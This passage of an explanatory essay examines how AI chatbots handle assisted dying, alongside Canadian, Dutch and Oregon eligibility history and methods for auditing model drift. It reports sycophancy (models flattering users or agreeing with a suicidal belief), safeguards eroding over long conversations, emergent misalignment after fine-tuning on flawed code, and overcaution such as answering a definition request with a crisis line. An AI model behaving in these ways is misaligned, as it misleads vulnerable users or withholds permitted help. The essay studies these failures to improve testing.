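Hunt's article appeared on a much less established site, but its version better explains the wording. "Great to hear from you" is an odd thing for a chatbot to write to its user but a common suggested reply to an email. If Hunt is right, the patient may never have seen the phrases, and a drafting tool failed to recognise bad news. That would still be a bad failure, but it wouldn't show how a chatbot responds to dying people. Hastie was also using the story to argue that Australians should run their own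 AI. The inquiry's official transcript should show which version is correct.

The Queenslander's version, if true, would be an extreme case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them instead of answering accurately and honestly. Training can cause it, because developers often reward models for replies that people rate highly, and people like being agreed with. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found that human raters sometimes preferred a well-written reply that matched the user's mistaken belief to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering.

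An authoritative doctor may put an idea into a patient's head, whereas a sycophantic model strengthens whatever idea the user brings. A patient who writes that his family would be better off without him needs someone to question that belief, but a model may inadvertently agree with it while validating his feelings. Sycophancy can also discourage assisted dying. If a woman writes that she is probably being selfish for considering it, the model might gently agree.

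### Three rules for a model

A company could adopt any of three rules on mentioning assisted dying. The table shows how each rule applies to two questions from a terminally ill user who lives where assisted dying is legal.

| Rule | Closest human counterpart | "How do I apply for assisted dying?" | "What are my options now?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise it, even when asked | Barry Nilsson's advice about phones and email | No answer | Treatment and palliative care only |
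| Answer when asked | Victoria's 2017 law; New Zealand | Full answer | Unclear, since she hasn't named it |
| Raise it only beside other care | Western Australia; Victoria's reform | Full answer, with other care | Assisted dying mentioned among the options |

The first rule makes sense for an insurer's chatbot but not for a general-purpose one. It keeps the model from suggesting death to anyone, but it also makes the model turn away people who have already thought of it.

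The third rule suits doctors better than models. A doctor in Perth who raises assisted dying has usually examined the patient and knows she is dying, whereas a model has only her account. In the earlier example of a detector for dying patients, 73% of the flags were wrong. If the model raised assisted dying with everyone flagged, some of them would be in a suicidal crisis, and mentioning palliative care in the same reply wouldn't make the suggestion safe.

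That leaves answering when asked, which is probably the best default for a general chatbot. Its weakness, as Victoria found, is that people who don't know about the law can't ask about it. A company can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what counts as asking. If a user writes that she is dying and wants to know *all* her legal options, omitting assisted dying would mislead her, so the model should mention it briefly, after palliative care and without recommending it. If she asks only how to manage her nausea, the model shouldn't bring it up. If someone writes that life is pointless and mentions no illness, the model should never introduce assisted dying, even to explain that they wouldn't qualify.

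The model can also suggest that a patient ask her doctor to go through every option. That would be especially useful in a place like South Australia, where the doctor may be waiting for her to ask.

Whichever rule a company picks, it also needs one about tone. When a user has decided to apply for assisted dying, the model shouldn't celebrate the decision or argue against it. It can acknowledge how serious the decision is, ask how the person feels about it, and correct any factual mistakes.

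### How to measure steering

Steering here means changing what someone wants by means other than giving them accurate information. A company could start by auditing its model's replies for steering. AlgorithmWatch did something similar for abortion and found that at least one in four queries to chatbots produced a link to an anti-abortion website (Moore, 2026, *Irish MEPs write to Health Minister as AI chatbots refer women*). Counting links is a crude measure, since a chatbot can link to a campaign group and still describe it accurately, but outsiders can easily repeat it.

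For assisted dying, testers could write the same factual question in two versions, one from a patient who leans towards applying and one from a patient who leans against. Clinicians who can't see the patient's message would then judge whether each reply favours applying. If *a* is the share of replies that favour it when the patient leans towards it, and *b* is the share when the patient leans against it, then

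sycophancy = *a* − *b*

average lean = (*a* + *b*) / 2

Suppose *a* is 80% and *b* is 20%. The average is a balanced 50%, but the 60-point gap means the model mostly tells patients what they already think. An audit that reported only the average would miss this. Replies that favour neither side should count as half, so a consistently neutral model scores zero for sycophancy and 50% for lean.

Researchers would need a randomised trial to find out whether the replies change anyone's mind, because an audit can't show that. The volunteers would be seriously ill but not in a suicidal crisis, and clinicians would be on hand throughout. Four groups would get the same facts about assisted dying and palliative care. The only differences would be who raised assisted dying (the volunteer or the model) and whether the model's tone was neutral or agreeable. The researchers would ask about interest in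 assisted dying before the conversation, a week later and a month later. Any difference between groups would then have to come from who raised the subject or from the model's tone.

The trial would have to be fairly large. About 11% of the dying patients in Emanuel and colleagues' study had seriously considered an assisted death for themselves. Researchers would need about 730 people in each group, or 2,900 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 11% to 16%. Detecting a rise of one percentage point would take about 16,000 per group, too many for a trial of dying people, although a rise that small could matter a great deal in a product with a billion users. If volunteers rated their interest from 0 to 10, researchers could detect smaller changes with fewer people and also see whether a model had made anyone less willing to consider an option they had wanted.

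## Eligibility limits that widened, and requests driven by missing care

An audit of a model's replies describes one version of it, and the next version may behave differently under the same rules. Eligibility for assisted dying has similarly changed when courts struck down limits, legislators rewrote them, or assessors began to read the same words more broadly. A broader reading is the hardest change to notice because nobody votes on it or publishes a judgment.

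### Canada from 2015 to late 2026

Canada has had all three kinds of change. In *Carter v. Canada* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the ban on assisted dying for competent, consenting adults whose "grievous and irremediable" condition causes them intolerable suffering, and it did not require that they be dying. In May 2016 an Alberta appeal court held that the same criteria could cover psychiatric conditions, according to *Medical Assistance in Dying and Mental Disorder* (2026), a report by Parliament's Special Joint Committee on Medical Assistance in Dying.

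The law Parliament passed a month later was narrower, because it required that natural death be reasonably foreseeable. Two disabled Quebecers, Jean Truchon and Nicole Gladu, challenged that requirement, and in 2019 the Quebec Superior Court found it unconstitutional. The federal government didn't appeal, and in 2021 Parliament created Track 2. This partly returned the law to what the Supreme Court had described in 2015, although the court had also limited its ruling to the circumstances of that case.

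Parliament initially excluded mental illness from Track 2 for two years. It then extended the exclusion twice, first to March 2024 and then to March 2027 (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-41*, 2026). Press reports of three delays presumably count the original two years. In June 2026 the parliamentary inquiry recommended making the exclusion indefinite, and on 27 October the government introduced a bill to do that (Aiello, *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*, 2026).

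The same bill would widen the law in another respect by allowing advance requests. Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026) gives the example of someone with Alzheimer's who specifies, while still able to decide, the circumstances in which they would want an assisted death. They would have to be suffering intolerably when those circumstances arose, and each province would decide whether to allow such requests.

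MPs voted 225 to 89 in November to send the bill to committee. The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026) reports that Marcus Powlowski, who co-chaired the inquiry, wants Parliament to vote on the two changes separately. The exclusion will expire on 17 March 2027 unless the bill passes.

A court could also reopen the question. Claire Elyse Brosseau, who wants an assisted death because of mental illness, is among those challenging the exclusion under Canada's Charter of Rights. On 3 September an Ontario court refused to exempt her while the case continues, but did not decide whether the exclusion is constitutional (Magennis and Carlson, *Federal Government to Indefinitely Extend Mental Illness Exclusion*, 2026).

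Assessors have had to interpret "reasonably foreseeable" for themselves. Vachon and Beauregard cite a Justice Department document under which the illness that causes the suffering need not be the one expected to cause death. They also quote guidance from the national association of assessors that lets a patient's stated intentions count towards whether death is foreseeable. Under that reading, which Parliament never voted on, someone who would otherwise face the 90-day minimum on Track 2 might qualify for Track 1, which has no minimum.

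The best recent evidence on how assessors decide comes from *Assessors' decision-making regarding applicant eligibility for Track 2 medical assistance in dying* (Pesut, Thorne and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 doctors and nine nurse practitioners in four provinces. The assessors broadly agreed on what capacity and voluntariness mean and what the 90 days are for. They differed in how they decided that a death was *not* reasonably foreseeable, which determines the track a person is on. They also differed on which ways of relieving suffering were reasonable, which determines what the person must seriously consider before an assisted death.

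The assessors also worried about the risks of finding someone ineligible, which could push borderline decisions towards approval. The study's 23 interviews can't show how often two assessors would disagree about the same person. Researchers could find out by giving many assessors the same files. Pesut and colleagues recommend that assessors discuss cases with their peers, which some regions already arrange.

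Without such discussion, a person refused by a strict assessor can look for a more lenient one. A Health Canada official told the parliamentary inquiry that provinces don't share assessments, and knew of no requirement that a later assessor consider an earlier refusal.

### The Netherlands and Oregon

In the Netherlands, case numbers have changed much more than the law. The Dutch Supreme Court held in 1994 that suffering without a physical cause could justify an assisted death, and the 2002 statute never excluded psychiatric patients. Yet the review committees counted two psychiatric cases in 2010 and 219 in 2024. Dementia cases rose from 25 to 427 over the same years, while all assisted deaths roughly tripled.

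Doctors may have lowered their standards, or more of them may have become willing to consider people who had always qualified. Kammeraat and Kölling (2020) studied psychiatric applicants to a specialist Dutch clinic between 2012 and 2018 and found that only about one in ten received an assisted death. That suggests the standard stayed fairly high, at least at that clinic. However, doctors disagreed in about a quarter of the psychiatric cases that Kim and colleagues read.

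Dutch law has also allowed written advance requests since 2002. In 2020 the Supreme Court confirmed that a doctor can follow one when dementia has left the patient unable to repeat the request. Such deaths are rare, and nearly all the dementia patients in the 2024 figures could still decide for themselves. If Canada's bill passes, assessors there will also have to work out what an old request means for someone who may now seem content.

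Oregon has dropped its residency rule and loosened its waiting period, but it has required an "incurable and irreversible disease" and a six-month prognosis since 1997. Even so, the state's annual summaries have listed conditions such as arthritis and hernia among patients' underlying illnesses. These may have been serious cases with fatal complications, but the summaries don't give that detail. In Colorado, whose law has the same six-month rule, doctors reported in 2022 that patients with severe anorexia nervosa had obtained lethal prescriptions. Many eating disorder specialists dispute that the illness can ever count as terminal.

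Eligibility can also depend on whether a patient receives treatment. In emails that Fabian Stahle, a Swedish critic of assisted dying, published in 2018, an official at the Oregon Health Authority accepted that a patient who declined life-prolonging treatment could count as terminally ill. The official thought one could argue the same for a patient who couldn't pay for the treatment. The emails show how a rule about prognosis can come to depend on what a patient can afford, though they don't show that anyone qualified this way.

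### Erosion or correction

Canada limited assisted dying to people near death in 2016, then removed that limit in 2021, creating Track 2 for people who are not near death. Critics see this as the erosion of a safeguard. Wilbert van Rooij, a psychiatrist, told the parliamentary inquiry that some clinicians have watched "safeguards stretch, criteria soften and procedure replace presence". The law professor Isabel Grant, in the special issue edited by Pullman and Flynn, argues that Track 2 is discriminatory because it treats the suffering that comes with disability as inherently worse than other suffering. Inclusion Canada's *Parliament Committee Got It Right on MAiD for Mental Illness* (2026) calls for Parliament to repeal Track 2. A United Nations committee on disability rights is "extremely concerned" about it, according to CKPG Today.

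Supporters reply that the old limit was unjust from the start, because a woman with four months to live could end her suffering while a woman facing thirty years of the same pain could not. Magennis and Carlson make a similar argument about mental illness, and want assessors to judge each person individually instead of excluding everyone with a particular diagnosis.

Three senators also dissented from the inquiry's recommendation. In their *Dissenting Report*, Moodie, Wallin and Wells (2026) complain that more than two-thirds of the inquiry's 44 witnesses had publicly opposed the extension, and they want the Supreme Court to clarify the law. If they are right about the witnesses, the testimony is a poor guide to what experts in general think. The witnesses could still be right that it is hard to know whether a mental illness is incurable.

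Much of this dispute depends on what the limit was for. If it only marked out who deserved help, widening it could correct an injustice. But it also limited the harm from mistakes, because a wrongly approved death takes weeks from someone who is dying and perhaps decades from someone who isn't. Parliament replaced it with the 90 days and the requirement for expertise, but nobody has measured how many wrong approvals those catch. Widening the limit through reinterpretation is harder to defend on either view, since it can exempt people from the extra protections without anyone having argued publicly that they don't need them.

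Eligibility limits sometimes hold or tighten. Alberta has voted to end Track 2, the federal government wants to keep the mental illness exclusion, and Oregon's prognosis rule has lasted almost thirty years. Track 2 deaths rose rapidly, from 463 in 2022 to 732 in 2024, but are still a small share of the total.

### Poverty, loneliness and missing services

Ontario's MAID Death Review Committee has examined Track 2 cases in which social problems were prominent. The Associated Press described two of them in October 2024. One was an unemployed man in his 40s with bowel disease and a history of mental illness and substance abuse. The committee called him socially vulnerable and isolated. A psychiatrist had raised assisted dying during a mental health assessment. The other was a woman in her 50s with severe chemical sensitivities, depression and suicidal thoughts. Clinicians granted her request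 after she failed to find housing that met her medical needs.

Ramona Coelho, a member of the committee, told the parliamentary inquiry that the committee's cases show "a failure to address suffering before ending lives". The law professor Jocelyn Downie pointed out to the same inquiry that the committee doesn't assess whether a case was legal. The committee also chose these cases to illustrate problems, so they can't show how common such deaths are.

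Ontario's overall figures are more useful for that. About 29% of the 116 people who died on Track 2 there in 2023 lived in the province's most deprived areas, which hold 20% of the population. That is roughly ten more people than expected by chance, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 37%. Living in a poor area also doesn't show that poverty caused the request, since long illness can make people poor.

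Health Canada's report on 2023 lists isolation or loneliness among the sources of suffering for 47% of people on Track 2, compared with 21% on Track 1. Clinicians could record several sources for each person, so this doesn't mean that nearly half of the Track 2 group died because they were lonely.

People who receive an assisted death are not mainly poor, however. Downar and colleagues' *Early experience with medical assistance in dying in Ontario, Canada* (2020) compared 2,241 recipients with everyone else who died in the province between 2016 and 2018. About 25% of recipients were in the highest income group, compared with 16% of the others. Recipients were also more likely to be married and much less likely to live in an institution. The study predates Track 2, but most recipients are still on Track 1. The Canadian Press' *Most assisted deaths in Canada come after cancer diagnosis, annual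 report finds* (2025) gives their median age in 2024 as 78. So the typical recipient can be an older, relatively well-off cancer patient while a small group on Track 2 is worse off than average.

Both sides can also find support in the data on services. In 2022 about 37% of recipients needed disability support, and clinicians recorded that about 90% of those people had received it. That is reassuring for most, but the remaining tenth, around 500 people, either went without support or had clinicians who didn't know whether they had received it. Support can also count as received even if it was inadequate. Seven people with chronic conditions each gave three interviews for a study in Pullman and Flynn's special issue. They valued other people's autonomy but seriously worried that poor health and social care could drive requests.

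The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* states that nobody can receive an assisted death "solely on the basis of a lack of social supports". That is true of the law, but a person whose illness qualifies her may still be asking now because she is about to lose her home. Assessors must tell Track 2 applicants about services such as counselling, disability supports and palliative care, and offer consultations, but they can't supply affordable housing.

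Requesting an assisted death sometimes gets patients the care they were missing. Lilian Thorpe, a doctor who testified at the inquiry, said that Track 2 requests have led patients to resources and treatment that improved their lives. Kevin Young of the Ontario Hospital Association warned that speeding up care for applicants can be unfair to others who are waiting. If asking to die were the quickest way to see a specialist, patients would also have an incentive to ask.

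### How a model's limits can move

The limits on an AI model can change in the same three ways. A company can rewrite its guidelines, as OpenAI did in October 2026. A court could order changes, as the US states suing OpenAI want, or a newly trained version can apply the same guidelines differently. That last possibility may be why, in tests by Stamatis and colleagues, three successive OpenAI models answered such different shares of the high-risk questions about suicide.

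Vague criteria are more likely to widen. Suppose a company tells its model to help with farewell letters if the user is "near the end of life". One version of the model might apply the phrase to hospice patients, the next to anyone with an incurable illness, and a third to anyone who feels that their life is over, including people in a suicidal crisis. The company could reduce this risk by defining the phrase and giving examples of who does and doesn't qualify. It should also assume that some users will describe their situation falsely, so meeting the definition should never unlock anything that would be dangerous if the description were untrue.

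Limits can also weaken within one conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that a model might correctly mention a helpline when a user first expresses suicidal intent, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) suggests one cause. The models tested drifted from their initial instructions within eight rounds of conversation, as those instructions received a shrinking share of the models' attention (the mechanism that weighs earlier text to choose the next word). Those models are now very old, and OpenAI has since reported large improvements in long conversations.

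Some failures in long conversations need no weakening at all. If *q* is the chance that any one reply breaks a rule, and the replies are independent, the chance of at least one breach in *n* replies is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If the chance of a breach in each reply (*q*) is 0.5%, a ten-reply conversation has a 5% chance of a breach and a 200-reply conversation has a 63% chance. Testers therefore need to measure the failure rate per reply both early and late in a conversation. If the rate rises, the safeguard is weakening; if it stays flat, the safeguard is holding, but heavy users are still more likely to encounter a breach because they receive more replies.

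Training a model to make an exception for some people can lead it to make the same exception for others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. This effect disappeared when the users in the training examples gave a legitimate reason for requesting the flawed code, such as a security class.

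Nobody seems to have run this experiment with end-of-life conversations, so the lesson is tentative. A company that trains its model to help dying patients write farewell letters should probably keep the reasons for helping in the training examples, including the confirmed diagnosis and the hospice team. It should pair those examples with nearly identical requests from people in crisis, where the right reply is different. Caution can also spread to requests that don't need it, as when Llama 2 responded to a request to define suicide by giving a crisis line.

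### When the reason is pain, money or loneliness

Suppose a 52-year-old woman in Hamilton, Ontario, has a painful nerve disease that is incurable but not fatal. She lives alone, her rent has gone up, and the pain clinic has a fourteen-month waiting list. She types, "I'd rather live, but I can't afford to. Do I qualify for MAID?"

The model should ask whether she is thinking of ending her life soon. Allison Crawford, chief medical officer of Canada's 9-8-8 suicide helpline, told the parliamentary inquiry that 7% of its calls and texts mention assisted dying. Among the people who mentioned it, 74% had thought about suicide in the previous two days, compared with 48% of other contacts. People who contact a suicide helpline are not typical of people who ask a chatbot about the law, but asking about a lawful option clearly doesn't prove that someone is safe.

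It should also answer her question by explaining that her illness might qualify her but poverty wouldn't, and that two assessors would decide after a process lasting at least 90 days. Withholding this until she had tried other services would be stricter than the law, which requires her to consider them seriously but lets her apply without waiting for them.

Most of the reply should then be about the first half of her message, because she wrote that she would rather live. The table lists what a model could do for each reason she might give.

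| Reason | A useful question | Practical help | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | What has she tried, and when is it worst? | A one-page summary for her doctor, and a request for treatment while she waits for the clinic | Assuming that nothing more can help |
| Money | Which bill or deadline is most urgent? | Working through benefit and housing applications, and finding a social worker or legal clinic | Presenting an assisted death as a saving for her or her family |
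| Loneliness | Whom would she like to hear from? | A message to one person, or a peer support group for her illness | Becoming her only company |

The model has to be honest about what care is available. Five phone numbers that all lead to waiting lists are not much better than a crisis redirect. If the clinic can't see her for fourteen months, the model should acknowledge that this is bad and help her ask what her family doctor can do in the meantime. It shouldn't tell her that her wish to die is only about money, because it has no way to verify that and she may find it insulting.

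### Comparing versions of a model

A company could detect drift by running every new version on the same set of conversations. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports such drift in GPT-4, which directly answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March 2023 and 5% that June.

An average can hide a lot of movement, so testers should compare the versions conversation by conversation. Of *n* conversations, let *b* be the number where the old version withheld help and the new one gives it, and *c* the number where the reverse happened. Then

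net drift = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

churn = (*b* + *c*) / *n*

Suppose a company tests 400 conversations and finds that *b* is 30 and *c* is 26. Net drift is only 1%, but 14% of the conversations got a different decision. Some of these changes will be due to chance, because models don't always give the same answer. Running the old version twice on the same conversations would show how many. Clinicians should then read the conversations that changed, since the new version may have begun helping people in crisis while turning away dying patients.

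The test set also has to be large enough to measure net drift precisely. With 14% churn, the margin of error is about 3.7 percentage points for 400 conversations. Reducing it to one point would take about 5,400 conversations.

Testers should compare each version with the first approved version as well as the previous one. If a company accepted any change under two points, its model could drift by almost 20 points over ten releases without raising an alarm. If the clinicians or AI judge grading the replies become more lenient over the years, a model that has loosened will keep getting the same score, so testers should also regrade some of the oldest replies each time.

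The company should record whether its guidelines changed between versions. If they did, it can check whether the replies changed as intended. If the replies changed but the guidelines didn't, someone at the company should have to decide whether to accept the new behaviour, and write down why, before the company releases the version.
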